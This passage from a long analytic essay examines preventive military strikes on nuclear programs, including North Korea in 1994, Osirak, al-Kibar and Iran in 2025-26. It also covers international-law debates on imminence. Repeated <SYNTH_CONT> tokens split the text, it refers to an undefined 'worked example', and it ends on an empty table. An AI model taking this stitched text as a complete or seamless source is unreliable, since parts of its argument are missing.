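In 1994 the United States came closer to war over a nuclear milestone with a known date. IAEA inspectors had found irregularities in North Korea's account of its plutonium and asked for a special inspection. North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In May 1994 it began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon.

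Inspectors wanted to examine selected rods to work out whether they were from the reactor's first load of fuel. The amount of fission products in a rod depends on how long it has been in the running reactor and on its position in the core, so the inspectors needed samples from known positions. If this was not the first load, North Korea might have replaced some rods during a long shutdown in 1989 and already extracted plutonium for a bomb or two. The operators unloaded the rods without preserving the information about their positions, and in early June the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

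A bombing raid could not have recovered that evidence, but it might still have stopped North Korea from reprocessing the fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly four to six bombs. After some months of cooling, North Korea could take the rods to the reprocessing plant on the same site. Unloading the reactor had also moved the radioactive fuel, and with it the risk of fallout, to a nearby cooling pond.

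Defense Secretary William Perry had his planners prepare an air attack on Yongbyon, and they were confident they could destroy the main buildings without spreading much radioactivity. Fuhrmann quotes him as saying afterward that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". As a first step, though, he proposed economic sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and reinforcements for the American troops in South Korea.

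The military estimated that a war with North Korea would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days and cost the United States more than $61 billion. Civilians would also have died, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. South Korea had seriously considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991. Its president in 1994, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told President Bill Clinton that he opposed an attack.

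On 16 June Clinton was meeting his advisers to choose among options for sending more troops when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had told Carter he would freeze the program and let the inspectors stay. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and stored the rods under IAEA supervision. In return the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

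In the worked example, the estimated casualties make K very large, and Carter's telephone call raised s within an afternoon. Perry's willingness to risk war is still evidence that Clinton's advisers did not regard reprocessing the rods as tolerable. If Kim had refused to deal, sanctions and reinforcements might have led to a war that neither side chose to start.

The freeze lasted eight years and broke down in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, during 2003, reprocessed the 8,000 rods. The Clinton administration had been ready to risk a war to prevent this, but President George W. Bush, whose army was invading Iraq that spring, did not order a strike. North Korea could still shell Seoul, as it could in 1994, and workers could move the rods, so an attack on the buildings might have missed the plutonium.

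North Korea tested its first device on 9 October 2006, twelve years after the crisis, with a yield of less than a kiloton. Nobody can tell whether bombing in 1994 would have gained more time or less. The time gained by the freeze is also uncertain, because the freeze did not account for any plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994.

### Kahuta, South Africa and Dimona

India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times. Fuhrmann dates these efforts to 1982 and 1984, under Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and to 1986–87, under her son Rajiv, and says that both leaders sought a joint operation with Israel. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India called off the raid at the last minute.

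Pakistan considered attacking India's nuclear installations in the same 1984 crisis, and an exchange of such strikes would have hurt India more. Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta had little radioactivity to release, while India had a research reactor running at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay, that could have caused serious fallout. Kahuta also had no start-up day to serve as a deadline for an attack. In December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they began exchanging lists of them in 1992. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998.

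In 1977 Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow asked Washington for help in attacking the Y Plant, where South Africa enriched uranium, but the Americans did not respond positively. In 1963 Washington had approached Moscow about acting against China's nuclear program, also without success. Western governments instead pressured South Africa, which abandoned the test site.

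South Africa later said that the planned test would have used a dummy core because the Y Plant had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium. The country did not have enough for a bomb until about two years later. It went on to build six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. An attack in 1977 would have been a response to test preparations that looked like the last step before a bomb but were a poor indication of how close the program was to success.

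Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona during the crisis of May and June 1967, possibly with Soviet help. Egyptian officers planned the raid even though the reactor had been running for more than three years and the fallout deadline had long passed. Egyptian aircraft flew over the site in May. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, which left Egypt unable to attack.

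### Comparison with the strikes that went ahead

| Case | Feared retaliation | Targets | Allied or partner consent | Alternative to force | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Limited, with Iraq at war with Iran | One reactor | Israel did not ask | French fuel controls, which Begin distrusted | Yes |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | Limited, if Israel kept quiet | One reactor | United States declined to join | An ultimatum, which Olmert rejected | Yes |
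| Iran, June 2025 | Reduced by Iran's losses in 2024 | Several sites | United States helped, then joined | Talks under way | Yes |
| Dimona, 1967 | Israeli attack, which came first | One reactor | Soviet help uncertain | Diplomacy over the wider crisis | No |
| China, 1964 | Against Taiwan or US bases | Two known sites, others suspected | Moscow refused | Deterring a nuclear China | No |
| South Africa, 1977 | Little | One main plant | Washington did not agree | Western pressure | No |
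| Kahuta, 1984 | Against India's own reactors | One main plant | Israel a possible partner | None agreed until 1988 | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | War in Korea | One complex | South Korean president opposed | A freeze, then the Agreed Framework | No |

The number of targets does not distinguish the strikes that were carried out from those that were not. Yongbyon, Kahuta and Dimona each had one main site, as Osirak did, but only Osirak was attacked. Iran had several sites in 2025 and was attacked. Soviet approval was important to Washington in 1964 because it would have reduced the danger of a wider war, but Israel attacked in 1981 and 2007 without its main ally. Having a diplomatic alternative does not explain the difference either, since Israel attacked Iran while talks were continuing.

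Fear of retaliation best distinguishes the strikes that were carried out from those that were not, with South Africa as the exception. This need not contradict Fuhrmann and Kreps, who found no such deterrent effect, because their data include raids that a government planned and then dropped for fear of retaliation. The comparison here is also limited, since it rests on eight cases and officials who decide against a raid have a strong incentive to record how dangerous it would have been.

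The leaders who attacked also expected more harm from the bomb than those who did not. Begin and Olmert believed that an Iraqi or Syrian weapon could destroy their country. By September 1964 most American officials thought they could live with a Chinese one. In both situations a milestone was weeks or months away, and leaders met because of it and had military options in front of them. The approaching date explains why they had to decide then, but their decisions depended on what they expected to lose by striking, how long a strike would delay the bomb and how much they feared the bomb itself.

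A rival faces a decision about a milestone only if it notices the milestone. The most important step in China's program before its first nuclear test was probably the production of its first highly enriched uranium, at Lanzhou in January 1964. American officials did not know about it and held no meeting on it.

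## Whether the declared points of no return were real

Governments that bomb a nuclear program often say that it was about to pass a point of no return. Whether that was true depends on what they thought would become impossible afterward. There are four possibilities:

- Nobody could prevent the bomb any more, whether by force, by diplomacy or by cutting off supplies.
- Outsiders could no longer see the program, so they would not know what to bomb or when.
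- No available weapon could destroy the program. This is the protection deadline.
- Weapons could still destroy the program, but the attacker would not accept the harm that a strike would do.

Only the last of these fits a reactor that is about to be fueled. After Osirak's start-up, France could still have withheld fuel, inspectors could still have visited, and the same bombs would have wrecked the building. The only difference would have been worse fallout, so this kind of deadline is real only for a government that refuses to cause that much harm.

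### How close Osirak was to a bomb

Warren Donnelly, who estimated the fallout over Baghdad, also estimated how long Iraq would have needed to make a bomb after the reactor started. His note is printed in *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's June hearings. A sophisticated bomb takes about 5 kg of plutonium and a simpler one about 15 kg. Donnelly doubled these figures to 10 and 30 kg to allow for material tied up in laboratories and workshops. The reactor might have made 1 kg a year in ordinary research use, if Iraq had fooled both the French technicians and the inspectors. At that rate Iraq would have needed 10 to 30 years.

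Donnelly thought the reactor would more likely have made 6 to 10 kg of plutonium a year if Iraq had run it only for that purpose. His physics supports the lower figure. He assumed that the reactor would make half a kilogram of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium it split. At 40 megawatts, it would have split about 12.6 kg of uranium in 300 days, which gives 6.3 kg of plutonium.

He concluded that Iraq might have had a sophisticated bomb within two years, or a simple one in somewhat more than two. By his own reckoning, 30 kg would take three to five years, so the second estimate is too short.

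The political scientist Dan Reiter collected other estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). The CIA gave its own estimate in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a secret assessment written two years after the raid. The table applies Donnelly's 10 kg and 30 kg to each estimate. A "blanket" is natural uranium packed around the core to absorb spare neutrons.

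| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Years to 10 kg | Years to 30 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly, ordinary research use | Up to 1 kg | 10 or more | 30 or more |
| CIA, no blanket | About 1 kg | 10 | 30 |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 5 | 15 |
| France | About 4 kg | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Donnelly, maximum production | 6–10 kg | 1–1.7 | 3–5 |
| CIA, with a blanket | Up to 10 kg | 1 | 3 |

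Israel's official assessment of the fallout assumed a 70-megawatt reactor, but Osirak's actual power was 40 megawatts. If Israel's plutonium estimate also used 70 megawatts, correcting it gives about 4.6 kg, close to the French estimate.

All these times assume that nobody stopped Iraq. Donnelly's two-year case also required a working reprocessing plant, a successful bomb design and a full set of finished parts ready for the plutonium, a combination he called unlikely. The State Department made a similar "high case" estimate of at most 10 kg a year and said that the assumptions behind it were "not now credible".

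Iraq's quickest route to a bomb, taking highly enriched uranium out of fresh fuel, did not depend on the reactor's start-up. Donnelly thought two cores of 12 to 15 kg each would have been enough for one bomb within weeks or months. But France had delivered only about 12 kg by 1981, and Donnelly did not find it plausible that Iraq could divert enough.

Much therefore depends on whether Iraq could have made plutonium unnoticed. Reiter argues that it could not. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in view of French technicians. It would also have used far more fuel than research would, which France, as the supplier, would have noticed.

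Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told the Senate committee that the inspections could fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months in 1980, and critics pointed out that it could black out the cameras by citing the war with Iran. Reiter answers that the French were there every day and that cameras would have monitored the site. But some of these safeguards were not yet in place in June 1981. The State Department told the committee that the IAEA was still negotiating its detailed arrangements with Iraq, including the use of cameras. The French technicians, one of the most important safeguards, also had a right to be at the site only until 1989.

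Even so, an Iraqi bomb could have been stopped after the reactor started up. On most of these estimates, France and the IAEA would have had years to notice the diversion and cut off the fuel.

### What the raid on Osirak changed

Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by putting more effort into building a bomb. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq would build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak remained in ruins.

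In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and goes further than Reiter. She concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb a decade later. But she finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability other Iraqis and a former weapons inspector have challenged. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to teach its engineers skills they would need if they later acquired a better reactor that was not under inspection. On that account,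 Osirak was still dangerous, but less immediately than Begin claimed.

The Duelfer Report, the American survey of Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, found that the raid on Osirak and Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor had compelled Iraq to pursue a more secret enrichment program by the mid-1980s. Jeffrey Lewis quotes this finding in *Osirak Revisited* (2005) and thinks the raid turned a "virtual" bomb program into a real one.

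The CIA did not see this happening. In a 1983 assessment, it called the raid a significant setback that had eliminated Iraq's short-term nuclear options until the reactor could be rebuilt. It judged that Iraq's long-term ambitions had probably not changed, but reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". It thought Iraq could not make bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help, and that even then Iraq would depend on a foreign supplier for a large reactor.

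The date was a fair guess, but Iraq took a different route. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, who later inspected Iraq's program, estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995. The raid was part of the reason the program had become harder for outsiders to see. The brief warns that such attacks can create "a false sense of security".

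Defenders of the raid argue that it closed the faster route. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett argues that Israel forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which brought supply and engineering problems that Iraq had not solved when the 1991 Gulf War began. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, wrote that the delay was just enough to keep Saddam from ever getting a bomb.

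Tamsett's case relies on Osirak making 25 kg of plutonium a year. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 70-megawatt reactor would have to run at full power every day of the year to make that much. Osirak could run at only 40 megawatts. Reiter also replies that Iraq could not have had a bomb by 1991 on either route, because its engineers had not finished the explosive lenses, the neutron source or the other parts of a weapon.

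That reply is strong for 1991 but weaker for later years. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have had enough uranium for a bomb by about 1995. With Osirak running, it might have had plutonium earlier, provided France and the inspectors had missed or allowed its production. Lewis says he would rather face a reactor under inspection than a secret enrichment program. Given the estimates above, that seems the better choice, though a government that distrusted France as much as Begin's did could reasonably disagree.

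### What followed at al-Kibar

The Syrian reactor had no plausible civilian purpose, which is good evidence that Syria wanted a bomb. But nobody had found a plant to separate the plutonium, so the reactor is little help in estimating how soon Syria could have had one.

By a rough calculation, Syria was probably at least two years from a bomb in September 2007, and perhaps much further. The Yongbyon reactor, which al-Kibar resembled, produces about 25 megawatts of heat. At one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, a Syrian copy would have made about 7.5 kg in 300 days, a little less than the IAEA's planning quantity for one bomb. The fuel would then have had to cool for months before workers could reprocess it. The IAEA's findings in 2026 indicate that Syria had made fuel but had only planned the reprocessing.

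The start-up was a real deadline for a government unwilling to bomb a running reactor beside the Euphrates. But it did not make a Syrian bomb unavoidable, because Syria still had to build and hide a reprocessing plant.

Nobody has shown that Syria tried to build another reactor. The Belfer Center's brief suggests why this raid may have worked better than the one on Osirak. A state with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding would take too much money and effort, while one that has mastered more of the technology has the means and a stronger motive to start again. Syria had one reactor and depended on North Korea for it.

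Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, makes it hard to give the raid full credit for Syria never building a bomb. Islamic State fighters held much of the area around al-Kibar for several years, and the government could hardly have finished a secret weapons program there during the war. The raid also left the rest of the program hidden. Inspectors did not learn of the 73 tonnes of uranium metal until almost nineteen years later, after Assad had fallen, though Syria could not have turned it into plutonium without a reactor.

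### Forecasts of an Iranian bomb

Predictions of an imminent Iranian bomb date back more than 40 years. Zenko's *Putting Iran's Nuclear Program in Context* begins with April 1984, when the British magazine Jane's Defence Weekly relayed press reports from the Gulf that a bomb was likely within two years. In early 1992, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*, a task force of House Republicans estimated a 98% chance that Iran already had all or nearly all the components of two or three weapons. The same year, Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, said that Iran could be "a serious problem" in three to five years, according to The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset*.

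In January 1995 The New York Times reported that senior American and Israeli officials thought Iran could be less than five years from a bomb. A book Netanyahu published that year put Iran three to five years from being able to produce weapons by itself (both passages are reprinted in Salon, 2010). In 2000, when those periods ended, Iran had no known working enrichment plant.

In January 2006 the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that Iran was "probably just months away" from the point of no return for a bomb, as the Carnegie Endowment's *No Military Options* (2006) reports. If he meant the moment when Iran's engineers learned to enrich uranium, he was about right, since Iran enriched uranium to reactor grade that year. But twenty years later nobody has shown that Iran has a bomb, so learning to enrich did not make one inevitable.

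Netanyahu later claimed that Iran would have a bomb no later than the summer of 2013. By January 2013, Israel had reportedly moved its estimate to 2015 or 2016. *Yet Another Estimate of When Iran Will Have the Bomb* (2013), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, called this change "progress of a sort".

A forecast can fail because people acted on it. Iran's halt to weapons work in 2003, the sabotage of its centrifuges and the 2015 deal may all have prevented a bomb. They do not explain why the forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s failed, because the predicted dates passed before Iran could enrich uranium on a useful scale. These lists were also compiled to show failures, so there was little reason to include cautious estimates that proved right.

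Some of the error comes from how intelligence services work. One defense of the Israeli approach, quoted in The Forward, is that people responsible for a country's safety must look at the worst case, while scholars at a Western institute can choose the most probable one. A worst-case estimate helps a government judge how early it might need to be ready, but it is misleading when a politician presents it as the expected date.

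The false alarms of the 1990s do not show that the 2025 alarm was also false. By 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for about ten bombs, whereas earlier forecasts had been based mostly on suspicion. But estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb still differed widely. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts thought that once Iran had enriched its uranium, it would need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while the Mossad thought it could build a crude device in 15 days. CSIS attributes much of the gap to the difference between a crude device and a weapon that fits on a missile.

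### What the strikes of 2025 and 2026 left

One part of Iran's program was beyond the reach of American bombs before the first attack. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment said that the United States had fired only Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan because its largest bomb would probably not have reached the lower levels there. CSIS notes that those levels are even deeper than Fordow. Most of the highly enriched uranium, the program's most important material, was probably in those tunnels, so the deadline for striking it before it became too well protected had already passed.

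Ynet reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium may be at Isfahan, as much as 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. At 43.75 kg per bomb, that would be enough for six bombs at Isfahan and about two at each of the other sites. Destroying or recovering the uranium at any one site would still leave Iran with enough for several bombs.

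These figures are uncertain. The IAEA said in its report of 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the current size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

Reports also conflict on whether Iran can reach the material. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still get to the uranium at Isfahan through a narrow opening. In June 2026 CNN reported that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances, which American sources said would make it harder for anyone to remove or destroy the uranium. Crissy (2026), in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, adds that sealing the tunnels could help Iran claim that it had no access itself. Iran could probably reopen tunnels it had sealed itself, but that would take time and satellites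 might detect the work.

CSIS estimated how quickly Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after the 2025 strikes. If Iran still had its 60% enriched uranium and a hidden reserve of centrifuges, it would need about six weeks to install nine cascades and then five to ten days to enrich, so CSIS gave a range of one to three months. If the 20% and 60% enriched uranium was gone, CSIS estimated at least six to twelve months. The steps it lists for that case would take nine to seventeen months if done one after another, so Iran would have to overlap some of them to finish in six.

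Both estimates depend on how many centrifuges Iran has, which nobody has counted because the IAEA has been unable to monitor their production since early 2021. Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that those in the three bombed plants had survived. But Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time.

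Iran would need longer to enrich enough uranium for a bomb than it would have in June 2025, but outsiders would be less likely to notice. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium for a year and a half, as Murphy reported. They blamed Iran for refusing access, and inspectors had long been ready to return. But Iran began refusing after the bombing, so the strikes helped cause a gap in knowledge that Israel could have cited as a reason to attack.

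Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026) describes Iran's nuclear doctrine as moving from calculated latency, in which Iran let others see how close it was to a bomb, to calculated ambiguity. If she is right, Iran now gains by leaving them unsure.

### False deadlines and postponed ones

The forecasts that Iran would have a bomb by 2000 were false deadlines, because the date passed without changing anything for those who might want to stop the program. Osirak's start-up was a true deadline for Begin's government, which feared the fallout from bombing a running reactor. The raid removed that deadline because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. If Iran was near a bomb in 2025, the strikes that year delayed it, but Iran kept the uranium and the knowledge, so the same danger can return.

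The worked example can show how much postponement a strike must achieve. Suppose that each strike delays the bomb by n years, that the program has a probability s of ending by itself in each year, and that the attacker strikes again whenever the bomb comes near. The expected number of strikes is

1 / (1 − (1 − s)^n).

With s = 0.10, if each strike delays the program by ten years, there are about 1.5 strikes on average. At a loss of 20 per strike, the total is 31, well below the loss of 100 from a rival bomb. If each strike delays the program by eight months, there are about 15 strikes and the loss is 295. The loss from strikes equals the loss from a rival bomb when each strike causes a delay of about 2.1 years.

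In a leaked assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded with low confidence that the 2025 strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. By December 2026, nearly eighteen months had passed without evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment. An eighteen-month delay would still mean about seven strikes and a loss of 137. The numbers in this calculation are invented, and the formula leaves out the benefit of the years without a bomb. A government that expected far more harm from an Iranian bomb could still prefer repeated strikes.

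A strike can also change s. If it makes the rival's leaders more determined, as apparently happened in Iraq, and s falls to 0.05, each strike has to gain more than four years to be worthwhile. If it convinces them that the program is hopeless, as may have happened in Syria, s rises and one strike may be enough.

### The path not taken

Nobody can observe how a program would have developed without the strike. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, and Tamsett and Reiter explain this in opposite ways. The absence of a bomb cannot show that the raid worked, though a bomb would have counted against it. Attackers have an advantage in this argument because they can credit the strike if no bomb appears and, if the program revives, say that things would have been worse without it.

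The United States chose not to bomb the Chinese and North Korean nuclear programs, and both reached a test. They don't show whether Iraq's program would have done the same if left alone, because they were larger or better protected and had different patrons and enemies.

Evidence from inside a program can narrow the plausible answers. Iraqi scientists' memoirs and the surveys after 2003 made it much harder to argue that Osirak was months from producing a bomb. Syria's new government has shown inspectors fuel that confirms the reactor was nearly ready. This evidence cannot show whether France would have cut off Iraq's fuel in 1984, or whether Assad would have finished a reprocessing plant. Inspectors have not entered Iran's bombed sites since June 2025, so even the physical evidence is missing there.

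## Imminence and the last window of opportunity in international law

A state can also defend a strike on legal grounds by claiming that time was running out. States may use force in self-defense only under narrow conditions, and lawyers disagree about how soon the feared attack has to be. Some would accept a strike years before the attack if it was the last chance to prevent it.

### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

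Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The Charter allows two exceptions: the Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves a right of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means helping another state defend itself. A state that uses the right must immediately report its actions to the Council.

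Lawyers disagree about the words "if an armed attack occurs". The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarizes, describes three positions. Some lawyers think a state may use force only after an attack has happened, and others also allow it against an imminent attack. A third group would allow force against more distant threats, especially existential ones, but Milanovic says most international lawyers find this view untenable. The International Court of Justice has not settled the dispute. Its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack (Wilmshurst 2005).

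Lawyers who accept force against an imminent attack usually start from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, which Schmitt (2003) recounts in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law*. Canadian rebels were using American territory as a base against British rule. About eighty British troops crossed into New York State, seized the rebels' supply ship, the *Caroline*, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain called this self-defense. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

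Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, draws three requirements from this correspondence. Force must be necessary, meaning the state has no reasonable alternative, and proportionate, meaning no greater than the state needs to defeat or prevent the attack. The attack must also be imminent.

Hugo Grotius gave the reason for requiring imminence in 1625, long before the *Caroline*. He wrote that the danger had to be immediate, because delay leaves time for other remedies or an accident to avert it. The worked example represents this chance as s, the probability that a program ends without a strike. The longer a state has to wait, the more years the program has to end that way.

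### The last-window reading

On the rival reading, an attack is imminent when the defender is about to lose its last chance to act effectively against it, even if the attack is far off.

President George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy moved toward this view. It argued that lawyers had traditionally looked for visible preparations, such as armies massing on a border, but that terrorists and hostile states could now hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. It said that the United States would act first if necessary, and that a greater threat made a stronger case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

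Schmitt proposed a stricter version in 2003. A state may strike first during the last possible window of opportunity, provided that the aggressor is almost certain to attack and has irrevocably committed itself to doing so. The state must also be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the Security Council would fail to stop the threat.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in 2012 about self-defense against terrorists and other armed groups. His Principle 8, whose opening JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, quotes, makes imminence depend on all the relevant circumstances. He names five:

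- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the scale of the harm it would probably do
- whether the defender is likely to have other opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

Bethlehem was writing about groups that hide and strike repeatedly. Lawyers who defend attacks on nuclear programs have since applied his list to states.

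The last-window argument for bombing a nuclear program assumes that the rival intends to attack, that it will be able to, and that the defender will have no later chance to prevent the attack. If any of these assumptions is false, the strike is preventive, and Schmitt considers preventive strikes unlawful unless the Security Council has authorized them.

It is hard to be sure of all three premises at once. A government that is 80% confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% confident that all three are true. To be 95% confident that all three are true, it would need to be more than 98% confident of each.

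The Bush strategy avoids this difficulty by requiring less certainty as the possible harm grows. In the worked example, the yearly risk needed to justify a strike falls from 2.5% to 0.2% when the loss from a rival bomb rises from 100 to 1,000. A government that believes a bomb would destroy its country could therefore justify a war over a yearly risk of one in 500. Schmitt's standard of near certainty would forbid that war, however much harm the bomb could do.

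### Osirak before the Security Council

After the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, Israel's ambassador to the UN, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that Israel had acted in self-preservation and under its right of self-defense. Two days after the raid, the Israeli government had already claimed that Iraq's bombs would be aimed at Israel and that Saddam Hussein had announced that the reactor was directed against Israel. It argued that the last chance to strike was before the reactor's expected start-up, because a later raid would cause fallout.

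Schmitt thought the raid was clearly proportionate because a few aircraft destroyed one target in a short time, but he left open whether it met the other requirements. The evidence of Iraq's intent consisted of threats, and there was no known plan of attack. Iraq also had no bomb, and by the estimates already discussed, it would have needed between one year and more than ten after the reactor started up to make enough plutonium for one.

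The fallout deadline marks the last chance to strike safely, but it is not evidence of when an attack is coming. A reactor built purely for research would have had the same deadline, and if French engineers had delayed the start-up by two years, the supposed imminence would have been delayed too. A protection deadline fits the last-window reading better, because once it passes, the state considering the strike is unable to carry it out, not just unwilling.

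Bethlehem's list gives the Israeli argument somewhat more support, because it includes the harm to bystanders that later action would do. Bombing the reactor after it was fueled would have endangered more Iraqis than the raid did. But this is one of five circumstances on the list, and it could hardly make an Iraqi attack imminent when it was so uncertain whether or how soon one would come.

On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981), which "strongly condemns" Israel's raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council noted the IAEA's statement that its safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily. It called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future and to put its own nuclear facilities under inspection, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions. *Security council resolution 487 (1981)* (1981) records a vote of 15 to 0, with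 the United States in favor.

Explaining the American vote, Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick told the Council that the United States based its judgment on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Brian Finucane's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) quotes a broader American explanation, that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not enough to justify force. Under this explanation, the last-window argument fails because there was no evidence that Iraq intended to attack.

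Politics also shaped the American vote. Documents in the University of Maryland's *The Osirak Air Raid* show that on 12 June President Reagan approved a strategy of condemning Israel harshly while refusing to punish it. Three days later his national security adviser, Richard Allen, wrote that the administration should treat the raid as a political question and did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, and these political motives make the vote weaker evidence of such a belief. Washington still chose, however, to support a text that called the raid a clear violation.

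The al-Kibar raid produced no comparable debate. Israel did not admit to it until 2018, so it had nothing to justify in 2007.

### The letters of June 2025

In 2025 Israel itself used the language of the last-window reading. Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, forwarded a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar four days after Israel's attack on Iran began. Sa'ar called the threat from Iran "existential and imminent", and described the attack as a last resort and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

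The window Sa'ar described closes when Iran gets the bomb, which may be long before Iran uses it, if it ever does. He linked getting the bomb to using it by citing Iran's threats to destroy Israel and asserting that Iran would aim its nuclear weapons there. He also cited the missiles Iran had fired in 2024 and its plan to build 10,000 more within three years. He never mentioned Article 51, and Orakhelashvili (2025), in *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, called his letter "rather sparse on legal detail".

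Schmitt had applied his own test the day before, in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He found that the attack failed the traditional requirement of imminence but might pass the last-window test, if one read each premise generously:

- **Intent:** Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades. Schmitt argued that whoever makes such threats should bear the risk that others will believe them, particularly when the threatened state's survival is at stake.
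- **Capability:** Nobody claimed that Iran had a bomb. Schmitt thought it reasonable to count a bomb that Iran would probably have soon, because it could assemble one in secret and store it where no attack could reach it.
- **Last chance:** Israel might have been unable to act once a weapon was underground. But another round of American talks with Iran was due on 15 June, and the IAEA board's finding could have led to more diplomacy.

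He concluded that there was a "colorable", or plausible, argument on either side. Milanovic thought the attack "almost certainly illegal".

The United States gave its justification in the *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (United Nations, 2025). Dorothy Shea, the acting head of the American mission, wrote that her country had acted in collective self-defense of Israel after peaceful measures were exhausted. She called Israel's attack the latest stage of an existing war and did not describe the threat as imminent.

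In the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, replied that self-defense requires an actual armed attack, and he cited Resolution 487 against the bombing of nuclear sites. He also wrote that the International Court of Justice had consistently ruled out force against potential future threats. The court did not go that far in 1986, when it left open whether states may use force against an imminent attack. His objection is fairer against an attack on a program with no finished bomb.

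| Premise | Osirak, 1981 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
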